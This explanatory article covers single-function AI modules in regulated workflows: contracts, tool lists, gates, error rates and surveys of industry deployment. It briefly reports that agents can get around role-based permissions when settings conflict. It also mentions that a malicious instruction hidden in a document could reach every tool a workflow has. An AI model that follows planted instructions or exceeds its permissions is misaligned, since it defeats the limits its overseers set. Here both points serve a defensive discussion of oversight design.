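# Single-function AI agents in regulated workflows

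## What a single-function agent is and how a workflow uses it

A single-function AI agent, or module, is a software component that uses a language model to do one predefined job in a larger process. It might read the dates and amounts from an insurance claim, check a company's details against a public register, or draft one section of a clinical study report. People decide in advance what information the module receives, what it must return and which other systems it may use. Ordinary program code decides what happens to the result. The larger process is called a workflow, and people also fix its order and branches in advance. A program called the orchestrator starts each step and passes data along. Banks, insurers, hospitals and drug companies build many of their AI systems this way.

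### Between a workflow and an agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but by itself it cannot look up a policy or send a letter. Developers add these abilities with tools, which are functions the model can request, such as a database query or an email service. The model writes the request as text, usually in JSON, a format in which named fields hold values. The surrounding software reads the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model. Because the model never accesses the database directly, the software can block any request.

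People call many different systems built from these pieces "agents". In *Building effective agents*, Willison complains that most people who use the word assume everyone shares their definition. He recommends a December 2024 post of the same name by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, because it picks a definition and keeps to it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the sequence of steps. In a workflow, code written in advance determines which model call happens when, whereas in an agent the model picks the steps and tools as it goes. The post recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable and consistent results, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. For many applications,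 a single well-prepared model call is enough.

A module sits between these two designs. Like an agent, it contains a model that interprets material nobody could write complete rules for, and it may use tools, sometimes over several turns. But it does not choose its task or what runs next. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for companies, advises teams to begin with "single-purpose agents that do one thing well" and to give each agent only the tools its task needs. So even Anthropic does not reserve the word "agent" for systems that direct themselves.

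*FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026), a formal theory of agent workflows by a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, provides a finer scale. Level 0 workflows contain no model. At Level 1, a model does some of the steps, but ordinary conditions in code still determine every branch. At Level 2, a model selects and combines procedures that people have already approved, and at Level 3 it writes new ones. A workflow made of single-function modules is at Level 1. The paper labels this level "AI agent", but under Anthropic's definition it would be a workflow. Shanghooshabad expects the great majority of production workflows in regulated fields to stay at Levels 0 and 1, but gives no count.

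### The parts of a module

Organisations have long written standard operating procedures (SOPs), which tell staff how to carry out recurring tasks. Shanghooshabad defines an SOP that an agent can execute as having a name, a description, inputs, outputs and a body of ordered steps. The formal definition adds a unique versioned identifier, optional outputs that appear only on some paths, and a scope, which lists the resources the procedure uses and the guardrails that apply to it.

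An agent's name and description define its role. In the FAOPs scheme, the smallest step may perform at most one external operation, such as one database read or one model call. A module that queries a company register and then has a model interpret the entry therefore counts as two steps. The paper's worked example is an invented workflow that issues a monthly bank statement. One of its steps reads both the transactions and the interest, so the scheme splits it in two to let staff test, retry and trace each read separately. After the split, only the step that writes a short summary for the customer needs a language model. The other steps handle lookups, arithmetic, a question to the customer, storage and delivery.

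An input/output contract lists the name, type and allowed values of each input and output field. If every step has a contract, a program can check the whole workflow before anything runs. In the bank-statement example, the check fails if the workflow saves the statement before creating the summary, because the saving step needs a field that no earlier step has produced. It also fails if a step needs a field that only one of two branches fills in. In their guide for managers, *How a structured workflow can rein in AI’s rogue agents*, Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026) say the design should also specify what happens when the model is uncertain or fails.

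The next item is the list of permitted tools. If every step can use all of a workflow's tools, a model that follows a malicious instruction hidden in one document can reach every system the workflow can reach. A separate list for each step limits the damage, provided something enforces it. Neither a prompt telling the model to use only certain tools nor a formal declaration does so. Shanghooshabad states explicitly that the checks in FAOPs only confirm that the declarations are complete and consistent. The orchestrator (the paper's "executor") has to block any call outside the list. The tool list also sets part of the module's decision scope, which is the set of choices and actions it is authorised to take. Organisations limit this scope for accountability as well as security.

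A gate is a check that an output must pass before the next step uses it. Anthropic describes gates as programmatic checks between the model calls in a chain, but a second model or a person can also check the output. Anthropic's reason for chaining calls is that each call becomes an easier task, although the whole chain takes longer.

For each step, the orchestrator then keeps a step record of the inputs, outputs, tool calls, any approvals, and the versions of the model, prompt and procedure. A database query on fixed data is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, but a language model may word its answer differently or reach another conclusion on a second run. Reviewers therefore need the stored output to see what the model originally answered.

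In FAOPs, a step ends by handing over its declared outputs, without its intermediate notes. The orchestrator adds those outputs to the case file and tests a plain condition, such as whether the balance is below zero, to decide what runs next. If the branch depends on a judgement, a model first writes the judgement into a field and code then tests that field, so the stored data show why the case took that path. FAOPs is a specification without an empirical evaluation. The only practical result it reports, which it describes as anecdotal, is that building a new agent now takes hours instead of weeks.

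### An insurance claim in three modules

In an invented example, a pipe bursts in a homeowner's kitchen on 3 April 2026. She sends her insurer a plumber's invoice for €1,840 and a claim form that gives the date of the leak as 03/04/2026. When her policy was renewed on 1 April, the deductible, the part of the loss she pays herself, rose from €300 to €500. The insurer runs the claim through three modules.

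| Module | Receives | Returns | May use | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `claim_id`, text of the form, text of the invoice | `policy_number`, `loss_date`, `cause` (burst pipe, storm, fire, theft, other, not stated), `amount_claimed`, and the passage behind each value | The two documents only | Code confirms that the policy exists and that the amount equals the sum of the invoice lines |
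| Policy comparison | `cause`, `loss_date`, `amount_claimed`, policy wording in force on the loss date | `clause`, `exclusions`, `deductible`, `match` (yes, no, unclear) | Read-only search of that wording | Code confirms that the clause exists; a claims handler takes every "unclear" |
| Letter drafting | `claim_id`, the handler's `decision`, `amount_payable`, `clause`, letter template | `letter_text` | Nothing | Code compares the amount and clause in the letter with the fields received; the handler reads the letter |

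The extraction module returns the policy number, 3 April as the loss date, "burst pipe" as the cause and €1,840 as the amount. The orchestrator uses the policy number and the date to fetch the right version of the policy and passes it to the comparison module, which finds a clause on escaping water and a €500 deductible, but no exclusion. Subtraction doesn't need a model, so code calculates the €1,340 payable. A claims handler reviews the file and approves the claim. The letter module starts only after this approval and receives the decision as a field. It cannot change the decision, send the letter or pay the money.

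Bulycheva and Schmedders outline the same order for a law firm that reviews contracts. Fixed rules identify the type of contract, and a series of narrow model calls extracts the key clauses into set fields. Rules then compare the clauses with the firm's standard positions, a model drafts a summary, and a lawyer signs it off.

Suppose the extraction module reads 03/04 in the American order and returns 4 March. The orchestrator then fetches the old policy, the comparison module reports its deductible of €300, code computes a payout of €1,540, and the letter states that sum. The insurer overpays by €200, although every step after the first worked correctly. Bulycheva and Schmedders repeat a costlier example from the consultancy McKinsey, in which an agent that processes credit data mistakes short-term debt for income, and the error carries through to the credit score and the loan approval.

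### Valid format, true content, authorised action

A schema, the machine-readable form of the contract, ensures only that an output's format is valid. It does not ensure that the content is true or that the module has authority for the action it requests. For example, the date 4 March can be valid under the schema and still be wrong. Discussions of reliable agents often conflate these three properties.

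The guarantee is strong for the format. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from complex documents, describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic provide it. The provider turns the schema into a grammar, which blocks any text that would break the format as the model generates its output. This technique, called constrained decoding, ensures that a date field contains a date, but the model can still give the wrong date.

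In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between meeting a schema and returning correct values. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every returned value with a verified answer. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, met the schema in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of its values were right, and it got the entire record right in 46.9% of cases. Some of the gap comes from strict scoring, which counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American". Singh and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, so the scores probably understate what current models can do with it. They work for JigsawStack, a vendor whose own model is in the ranking. These limitations don't change the finding that output can pass a schema check and still contain wrong values.

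A smaller experiment distinguishes the errors that a schema fixes from those it doesn't. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small open models on 14 tasks, with and without constraining their output to a schema. The constraint raised the share of outputs that met the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. On a receipt task, two models returned prices as text, such as "$4.98", without the constraint, and returned the correct numbers with it. Another task required two calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model made only the search call, with or without the constraint, because the schema accepted a single call. A slightly larger model made both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

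The pattern is similar for tool calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied a schema to four model families on a standard function-calling test. The schema did not improve accuracy for the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already well formed. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 percentage points and accuracy by 5.5.

A schema can even make the content worse. Under an ordinary prompt, a model that cannot find a value may leave the field empty, but if the schema requires the field, the model has to write something. *ExtractBench* found that accuracy can decline under the providers' constrained modes for this kind of reason, which is a good argument for permitted values like the "not stated" in the extraction module above. Preventing formatting mistakes also removes a possible warning of other errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero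 Errors* (2025), which splits a long task into the smallest possible steps, treats a formatting mistake as a sign that the reasoning behind the output may be wrong too.

Other checks are needed to confirm that the content is true. In the claim, a gate that compared the loss date with the plumber's call-out date on the invoice would have stopped the misread date. The stored source passage for each value also helps, because a handler can quickly see that the form reads 03/04.

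A module's output can be correct even when the module has no authority to act on it. Suppose the letter module had access to the payment system and paid €1,340 into the homeowner's account before the handler had looked at the file. The payment order would be correctly formatted and the amount would be right, but the insurer would have paid a claim that nobody had approved. A more accurate model would not prevent this. The orchestrator has to keep the payment tool out of the module's reach and release the money only when the record contains an approval. Authorization does not ensure accuracy either, because a module authorized to draft the letter can still put the wrong sum in it.

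### How errors add up over a chain

Small error rates matter in a workflow because a case usually needs every step to be right. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^n$. Ten steps at 95% give $0.95^{10} = 0.599$, so about four cases in ten contain a mistake. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes a system for clinical workflows, makes the same calculation using a measured success rate of 97.08% for calls across the workflow's boundaries. At that rate, a process with ten such calls would succeed about 74% of the time.

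Gates change the sum. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the success rate of a step that has a check and a repair attached:

$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)\,c\,r$$

Here $c$ is the share of errors that the gate catches, and $r$ is the share of caught errors that the repair fixes. $f$ is the share of correct outputs that the gate wrongly flags, and $b$ is the share of those wrongly flagged outputs that the repair then spoils. If a gate catches 80% of errors with no false alarms, and the workflow allows one retry that succeeds as often as the first attempt, each step's success rate is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988$. The success rate for ten steps together is $0.988^{10}$, about 88.6%.

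Most remaining failures are errors the gate never flagged, so extra retries help little. Unlimited retries would raise the chain's success rate to about 90%, while a gate that caught 95% of errors would raise it to about 95% with a single retry. False alarms can undo the gain. If the gate that catches 80% of errors also flagged a tenth of the correct outputs, and the repair spoiled half of those, the chain would succeed 54% of the time, less often than with no gate.

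All of these figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors rarely are. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the assumption by having models do segments of long software tasks first separately and then in sequence. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of them. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because a chain was marked only on its final result and on the earlier checks that later steps depended on. The rest comes from clustered failures. A model that completes the start of a task tends to complete the remainder, so errors are concentrated in a few hard tasks and more of the others finish without errors. In the extreme case, if every step failed on the same 5% of claims, a ten-step chain would succeed 95% of the time.

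Dependence between steps can also lower reliability. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that agents' reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if steps failed independently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for a coding agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably account for some of that drop, because both the first edit and later ones are more likely to fail on them.

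In a workflow with gates, the most harmful dependence is between a module and its checker. The 88.6% figure assumes that the gate still catches four errors in five when a confusing document has misled the module, and that a second attempt at the same document is as likely to succeed as an attempt at a new one. If the gate is another language model, the first assumption is doubtful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. A different kind of model may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that graded the same material as a commercial decision model repeated nearly all of its confident errors. If shared mistakes cut the catch rate from 80% to 40%, and the retry fixed only half of what the gate caught, each step would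 reach 96% and the ten-step chain 66%, not much better than the 60% it reaches with no gate. A check in code, such as adding up the invoice lines, at least shares no training data with the module.

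## How firms were building agents in 2025 and 2026

Few companies publish how their agents work, so it is hard to know how common single-function modules are. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed and interviewed people who build agents. Most of the interviewed teams fixed the order of tasks in advance, and most of the surveyed systems could take only a few steps before a person had to intervene. However, the study covers many industries, and its data end in November 2025. Newer surveys of financial firms found similar caution, while data from coding tools show people letting agents work alone for longer.

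### Twenty interviews and 86 deployed systems

Pan and colleagues work at three American universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose agents already had real users. Fourteen teams had agents in full production and six had agents in a pilot. They also ran an online survey that drew 306 valid responses, and kept the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so most of the survey's percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

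Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used structured workflows and only one let its agent explore freely. That agent updates old code to run on newer versions of a data-processing system. It works in an isolated environment, where automatic tests check its changes before they reach the live system.

The survey asked how many steps an agent could take before it needed input from its user. Of the 60 systems with an answer, 68% could take at most ten steps and 47% at most four. The paper also gives these limits as "fewer than 10" and "fewer than 5", but the questionnaire offered "ten or fewer" and "four or fewer". A step here is one small action by the agent, so a module that makes several tool calls can use several steps.

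Of the 31 respondents who listed how they checked their agents' outputs, 74% used human review, 52% used a second model as a judge, and 42% used rules in code. The survey question doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", because respondents ticked every method they used and the human category also included red teaming, in which people try to break a system with misleading prompts. The interviews are better evidence that people check outputs routinely, because every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review outputs.

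Teams relied on people partly because 15 of the 20 interviewed had no benchmark, meaning a set of test tasks with known answers. Without one, a team has trouble measuring how often a module makes mistakes or what share of them a gate catches. Human review is also practical when nobody needs an answer immediately. Two-thirds of the 53 systems with data on response time could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background.

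### An insurance-approval agent and the limits around it

Health insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and clinicians spend time preparing the requests. Case C01 in the study is an agent that helps clinicians with this work. It always looks up what the patient's insurance covers first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent completes each task by itself but cannot change the overall objectives.

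A second model gives each response a confidence score. The workflow sends low-scoring responses to experts, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The sample lets experts find any bad responses that the model scored highly, which nobody would otherwise see.

Testing the agent was slow because regulated fields have little public data. Experts had to prepare the test cases, and collecting and labelling them took months. Once the agent was in use, the team learned of some mistakes only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in a patient's approval. Pan and colleagues give no accuracy figure for C01, so the case shows how a team built such an agent, but not how well it works.

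Even when tasks run in a fixed order, an agent can have a lot of freedom within each one. Some of the structured workflows in the study consisted of a single agent that retrieved documents through tool calls, while others had more than 20 subtasks. So not all 16 teams built single-function modules in the strict sense, where every step has a contract and a tool list.

The interviewed teams also restricted what their agents could touch:

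- Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates outages in computer systems. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and human engineers carry it out.
- Three teams ran their agents in sandboxes or simulated environments.
- One team put wrapper interfaces around its production tools. The agent can call only these simplified functions, which hide the details of the systems behind them.
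- One team gave its agent role-based permissions that match those of the person using it. The team reported that agents can get around these permissions when tools or documents have conflicting settings.

Teams also relied on prompts to keep agents within bounds, although a prompt cannot enforce a limit.

### Reliability and regulation

The survey offers little support for the common explanation that regulators' demands are the main cause of these limits. Twenty-nine respondents ranked five categories by their importance for further development and deployment. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, speed and the ability to handle more users, came first for 38%. Compliance and user trust came first for 17%, and transparency and governance for 3%.

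The interviews also support this. Many of the 20 teams built tools for software engineers, such as agents that optimise database queries or complete code, which no financial or medical regulator oversees. If teams in these fields also fix the order of tasks and keep people involved, regulation cannot be necessary for the pattern, and being unable to test an agent properly is reason enough to limit it.

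Regulation may still affect banks and hospitals. The percentages correspond to eleven people, five people and one person, and the question was about current priorities, not why a team had chosen a workflow. A team that has already dealt with compliance may rank it low. Five interviewed teams reported that fitting an agent into older systems, with their existing security and compliance requirements, had reduced what it could do. The categories also overlap, since a bank that worries about the reliability of its credit decisions also has to answer to its regulator for wrong ones. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare regulated and unregulated firms that use agents for similar work, which Pan and colleagues do not do.

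Pan and colleagues' sample would be a poor basis for conclusions about regulated firms, because it was not limited to them. Of the 69 systems with a stated domain, 44% were used in finance and banking, but a system could be counted in several fields. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues found participants through their own professional networks and at events about agents, and they relied on what participants told them without auditing the systems. They present the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work and warn against reading them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

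The survey focuses on deployed systems. When Pan and colleagues include prototypes and research systems, they find that agents take more steps before a person intervenes. Pan and colleagues interpret this as teams tightening control before production, but it could also be that systems with more freedom never reach production.

### Fixed workflows without human approval

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) reached a less reassuring result about human oversight. The study analysed 6,003 public templates that use a language model, shared by users of n8n, an open-source platform on which people connect models, databases and other services in a visual editor. Starting from each model in a template's JSON file, a program followed the connections for up to six steps to see whether the output could reach an external action, such as sending an email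 or a chat message.

| What lies between the model and an external action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow logic, such as a condition or a parser | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| No detected logic or human approval | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Human approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| No path to an external action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No model that the program could trace | 372 | 6.2% |

The templates resemble the structured workflows that Pan and colleagues describe, since their builders set most of the order and branches in advance. But fewer than 3% of the templates require a person to approve the output, whereas human review was the most common check among deployed systems.

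Part of the difference comes from what a workflow file contains. It records the components, their settings and the connections between them, but not what the model wrote, whether a fallback branch ever ran, or whether anyone uses the template. It also omits human review that happens outside the workflow. For example, one template sorts incoming Gmail messages and saves a suggested reply as a draft. A person still has to send the draft, but the file contains no approval step. Many public templates are also tutorials or demonstrations, and a company that copies one may add its own checks.

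Other features of the method make the templates look more controlled than they are. Tang and colleagues put a workflow in the "logic" group if at least one path from a model to an action passed through a condition or parser, even if another path had no check. A parser may also check only the output's format. Only 684 templates, about 11%, had error handling that the researchers could trace to a model's output.

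One of their case studies, a template for tracking invoices, has much stronger checks. A user uploads an invoice to Slack, software converts it to text, and a Claude model extracts the vendor and the amounts. Code then fixes the output's format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing database records. If the case is ambiguous, a person decides whether to approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. These checks can still miss a wrong amount, because none compares the extracted values with the original invoice.

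Because of these limitations, the 2.8% is not an estimate of how often companies have people approve an agent's actions. It does show that people can easily build a fixed workflow that acts on a model's output without a person's approval, so a firm that wants approval has to design it in.

### Longer runs in coding

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence of growing autonomy, mostly from software engineering. Anthropic used its own records of Claude Code, its coding agent, to measure how long each turn lasts. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by a user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one in a thousand turns exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

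The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that rapid growth in users and a return from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work after the holidays may explain the decline. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

New users let Claude Code act without asking them to approve each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

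For other industries, the study uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface, which companies use to build their own agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of these calls. No other field, including finance, accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

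These estimates are rough. A Claude model classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but the researchers could not see reviews done later in a customer's own systems. They also counted individual calls, so an agent that makes hundreds of calls for one task counts more in the results than a module that makes only one.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action. The company sells the models, so it has a commercial interest in both conclusions. Its report also gives a good reason not to extend the coding results to regulated work. Engineers can run code to see whether it works, but checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Watching an agent work does little to protect a lender if mistakes are noticed only when an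 experienced analyst redoes the assessment.

Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This shows that adoption grew, but not how much freedom each agent has.

### More agents in banks, but little authority

Financial firms have also adopted agents quickly. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, summarizes responses from 196 financial firms to two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. 80% of the firms had already deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most of the agents recommended an action and left the decision to a person. Only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers,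 execute trades or start payments.

Comparing this result with the regulators' previous survey, from 2024, cannot show whether autonomy grew, stayed level or fell. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 2% of AI use cases in the 2024 survey made fully autonomous decisions, whereas the 2% from 2026 is a share of firms. The older figure also covers mostly other kinds of AI, since the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's agents, at only 17% of use cases.

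International figures also suggest that agents have a small role so far. In November 2026, Boston Consulting Group studied 26 banks that are important to the global financial system. In 88% of them, agents made up no more than a tenth of the bank's AI systems, according to Infor.pl's Polish news article *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce*.

The article also describes two banks that use agents for narrow tasks. At PKO Bank Polski, an agent reads customers' messages, identifies the topic, assigns a category and proposes what to do next. The bank claims this cuts handling time by up to 70%. At Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, several agents analyse suspected debit-card fraud and recommend an outcome, and staff make the final decision. The agents supported staff on more than 10,600 cases in 90 days, and Lloyds reports that over 90% of the recommendations were accurate.

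Lloyds also reports that staff changed the recommendation 30% less often than before. This could mean that the recommendations improved or that staff were checking them less carefully. The bank would need to compare a sample of accepted recommendations with independent decisions to find out.

A global survey by the University of Cambridge links greater autonomy with narrow tasks. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had moved beyond a pilot. The firm thinks these 21% are mainly financial technology companies, which can give agents more autonomy in "well-defined, repeatable tasks" because their products have built-in rules and risk limits. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reports that four of the five most common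 uses of AI are in the back office. Process automation is the most common, with 79% of respondents at the pilot stage or beyond.

*Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (Shinde, 2026) describes a similar division, based on a survey of 40 executives at 18 Indian lenders by Zeta, a banking technology vendor. The lenders use AI for low-stakes work that people can review, such as handling documents, and much less for complete workflows or decisions with serious consequences.

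CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. These figures imply that about 58% of all the firms had agents with some autonomy, compared with the 2% in the UK survey that reported broad autonomy. The two results can both be correct if "autonomy" includes an agent that sorts mail without asking first. An agent that approves loans has far more authority, so a survey that counts both kinds together cannot show how far firms have widened their agents' decision scope.

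Banks expect to give AI more authority. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products. In the survey, 41% said their bank already used agents, and 76% of banks expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031. That forecast covers every kind of AI, so it cannot be compared directly with the UK figures on agents. Only 18% of the banks had fully working governance processes for AI, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that exceeded its limits.

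## Data processing for insurance approvals and invoices

Turning documents into data suits single-function modules because people can usually name the fields in advance and check the values against the page. XY-Corp's 2026 project *Compiled AI* takes this design further than most. A language model writes the workflow's code once, before any cases are processed. The code then runs unchanged and calls a model only for narrow jobs, such as finding a diagnosis in a patient's chart. XY-Corp, which sells automation to healthcare organisations, tested the method itself and acknowledges that no other developer has adopted its tests yet.

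### Writing the workflow once

A person starts by describing the workflow in YAML, a text format for settings. Software selects a template and some ready-made components, for example for querying a database or sending a notification. A model then writes the business logic that connects them. Because the components already exist and have passed tests, the model has little opportunity to invent a database field or a call to a system that doesn't exist. The finished code has to pass four checks:

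1. For security, scanners search the code for known weaknesses and for passwords left in it.
2. For syntax, other tools confirm that the code is valid and that its data types fit together.
3. For execution, the code runs on sample inputs in a sandbox.
4. For accuracy, a program compares the outputs with a stored set of correct answers.

If the code fails a check, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times. Code that passes all four checks goes into use. On Shanghooshabad's scale, this code is a Level 1 workflow, even though a model wrote it, because no model chooses a branch while a case is running. Code blueprints similarly divide the work between fixed code and narrow model calls.

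The checks cannot detect errors in the description itself. If someone writes the wrong coverage rule into the YAML file and bases the expected answers on the same misunderstanding, the code will pass and then apply the wrong rule to everyone. XY lists this among the method's limitations. In the company's commercial product, a model also writes the YAML file, according to an account by XY's engineers published by Temporal (2026), the vendor of the underlying workflow engine. The user describes the task in ordinary language, tests the workflow one step at a time and can reject any step. The user's tests are then the main protection against a misunderstood rule.

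Fixed code should also be easier to audit than a model's reasoning, since a reviewer can trace a decision to particular lines, but the generated code is hard to read. Its average cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, was 23.8, compared with about 8 for code written by people. XY-Corp's own target is under 10.

### The approval of a GLP-1 drug

XY illustrates the method with prior authorisation, which is approval from the insurer. In case C01, clinicians use the agent to request it. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes healthcare providers that use AI to automate their requests and insurers that use it to sort and evaluate them. It warns that automation could produce more back-and-forth between the two without reducing costs. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Using AI to Reduce the Burden of Prior Authorizations*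 describes a tool that combines a patient's notes, laboratory results and medications with the insurer's criteria and drafts the request.

XY's example covers an insurer's decision on a patient's request for a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for type 2 diabetes and obesity. A model reads a summary of the patient's chart and returns four facts. These include the patient's A1C, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and whether step therapy has failed, meaning that the patient has tried the treatment the insurer wants people to use first, without success.

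| Extracted fact | Type | Does the coverage rule use it? | Range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of type 2 diabetes | Yes or no | Yes | None |
| A1C | Number | No | Between 3 and 20, in the compiled code |
| Body-mass index (BMI) | Number | Yes | Between 10 and 100, in the YAML file |
| Failed step therapy | Yes or no | Yes | None |

Ordinary code makes the decision. It approves the request if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the BMI is at least 30 and step therapy has failed, and denies all other requests. The model is not given the rule and cannot approve anything. If the A1C is outside its range, the code sends the case to a person. Otherwise, it records the decision and the version of the rule, and returns the result.

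In the example, the compiled code checks the A1C, which has no effect on the decision, but contains no visible check of the BMI, which can decide the case. The step that calls the model may apply the BMI limits from the YAML file, but the printed code doesn't show this.

### A correct rule applied to a false fact

Suppose a woman without diabetes is 1.65 metres tall and weighs 84 kilograms, so her BMI is $84 / 1.65^2 = 30.9$. Step therapy has failed, and the insurer should approve the drug. But her chart contains a note from two years ago that gives a BMI of 28.4, and the model returns that number.

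The value, 28.4, has the right type and lies within the limits of 10 and 100. Her A1C is normal, so nothing sends the case to a person. The code compares 28.4 with 30 and denies the request. It has applied the rule correctly to an incorrect value, and would deny the request whenever it received the same four values.

Some mistakes wouldn't change the decision, such as returning a BMI of 33 for a patient whose BMI is 38. Average extraction accuracy could hide the mistakes that do, so an insurer that wants to know how many decisions are wrong has to measure errors near the threshold separately. The yes-or-no fields are riskier, because any mistake in them can change the outcome. If the model reads "mother has type 2 diabetes" as the patient's own diagnosis, the code approves the drug whatever the patient's BMI. The schema also lacks a "not stated" value, so a summary that doesn't mention step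 therapy can lead to a denial.

Better gates would catch some of these errors. The model could return height, weight and the date of each measurement, and code could then reject old measurements and calculate the BMI. The insurer could also have a person review every denial, or at least those that depend on a BMI close to 30. XY's engineers write in the account on Temporal's site that healthcare workflows regularly pause for human review, but the GLP-1 example requires a pause only for an implausible A1C.

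The log has a similar weakness. Its entry records the decision and the rule version, but not the BMI the rule used. The workflow engine keeps its own history, which may contain the missing value. Without that value, a reviewer would see that version 1.0 denied the request but not why, and the insurer might learn of the error only when the patient complained.

The extraction module in this example doesn't make the decision, but its four values completely determine the outcome. EU rules can nevertheless be more lenient toward AI that only turns unstructured text into structured data.

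### When compiling saves money

XY's first experiment used 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a system can choose the right function for a request and fill in its parameters. XY's method and three baselines all used Claude Opus 4.5. The baselines were a direct call to the model for every transaction and two common agent frameworks, LangChain and AutoGen.

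The economic argument depends on how often a workflow runs. Let $G$ be the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and vendors charge for, needed to write the code once. Let $r$ be the tokens that a direct call uses per transaction, and $c$ the tokens that the compiled workflow still uses per transaction. After $n$ transactions, direct calls have used $rn$ tokens and the compiled workflow has used $G + cn$. The two are equal when $G + cn = rn$, which gives the break-even point:

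$$n^* = \frac{G}{r - c}$$

In the experiment, writing the code took 9,600 tokens, and the compiled code then ran without a model. A direct call took 552 tokens per transaction. The break-even point is therefore $9{,}600 / 552 \approx 17.4$ transactions, so the compiled workflow uses fewer tokens in total from the 18th transaction on. After 1,000 transactions, direct calls would have used 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many as the compiled workflow. LangChain would have used 740,000 and AutoGen 805,000.

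If the workflow still needs a model to extract data, at 400 tokens per case, the break-even point would rise to $9{,}600 / 152$, or about 63 transactions. If extraction used as many tokens as the direct call, compiling would never break even. The break-even point of 17 transactions therefore doesn't apply to the GLP-1 example, where a model has to read every chart.

In XY's cost model, tokens a model writes cost five times as much as those it reads, and a direct call costs about 2.15 cents. On token costs alone, the company could break even after 7 to 34 transactions, depending on how many of the 9,600 tokens the model wrote. Staff time matters far more. If describing the workflow, preparing the correct answers and reviewing the code took $1,000 of staff time, the company would need about 46,500 further transactions to recover it. A large insurer might process that many, but a small clinic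 probably wouldn't.

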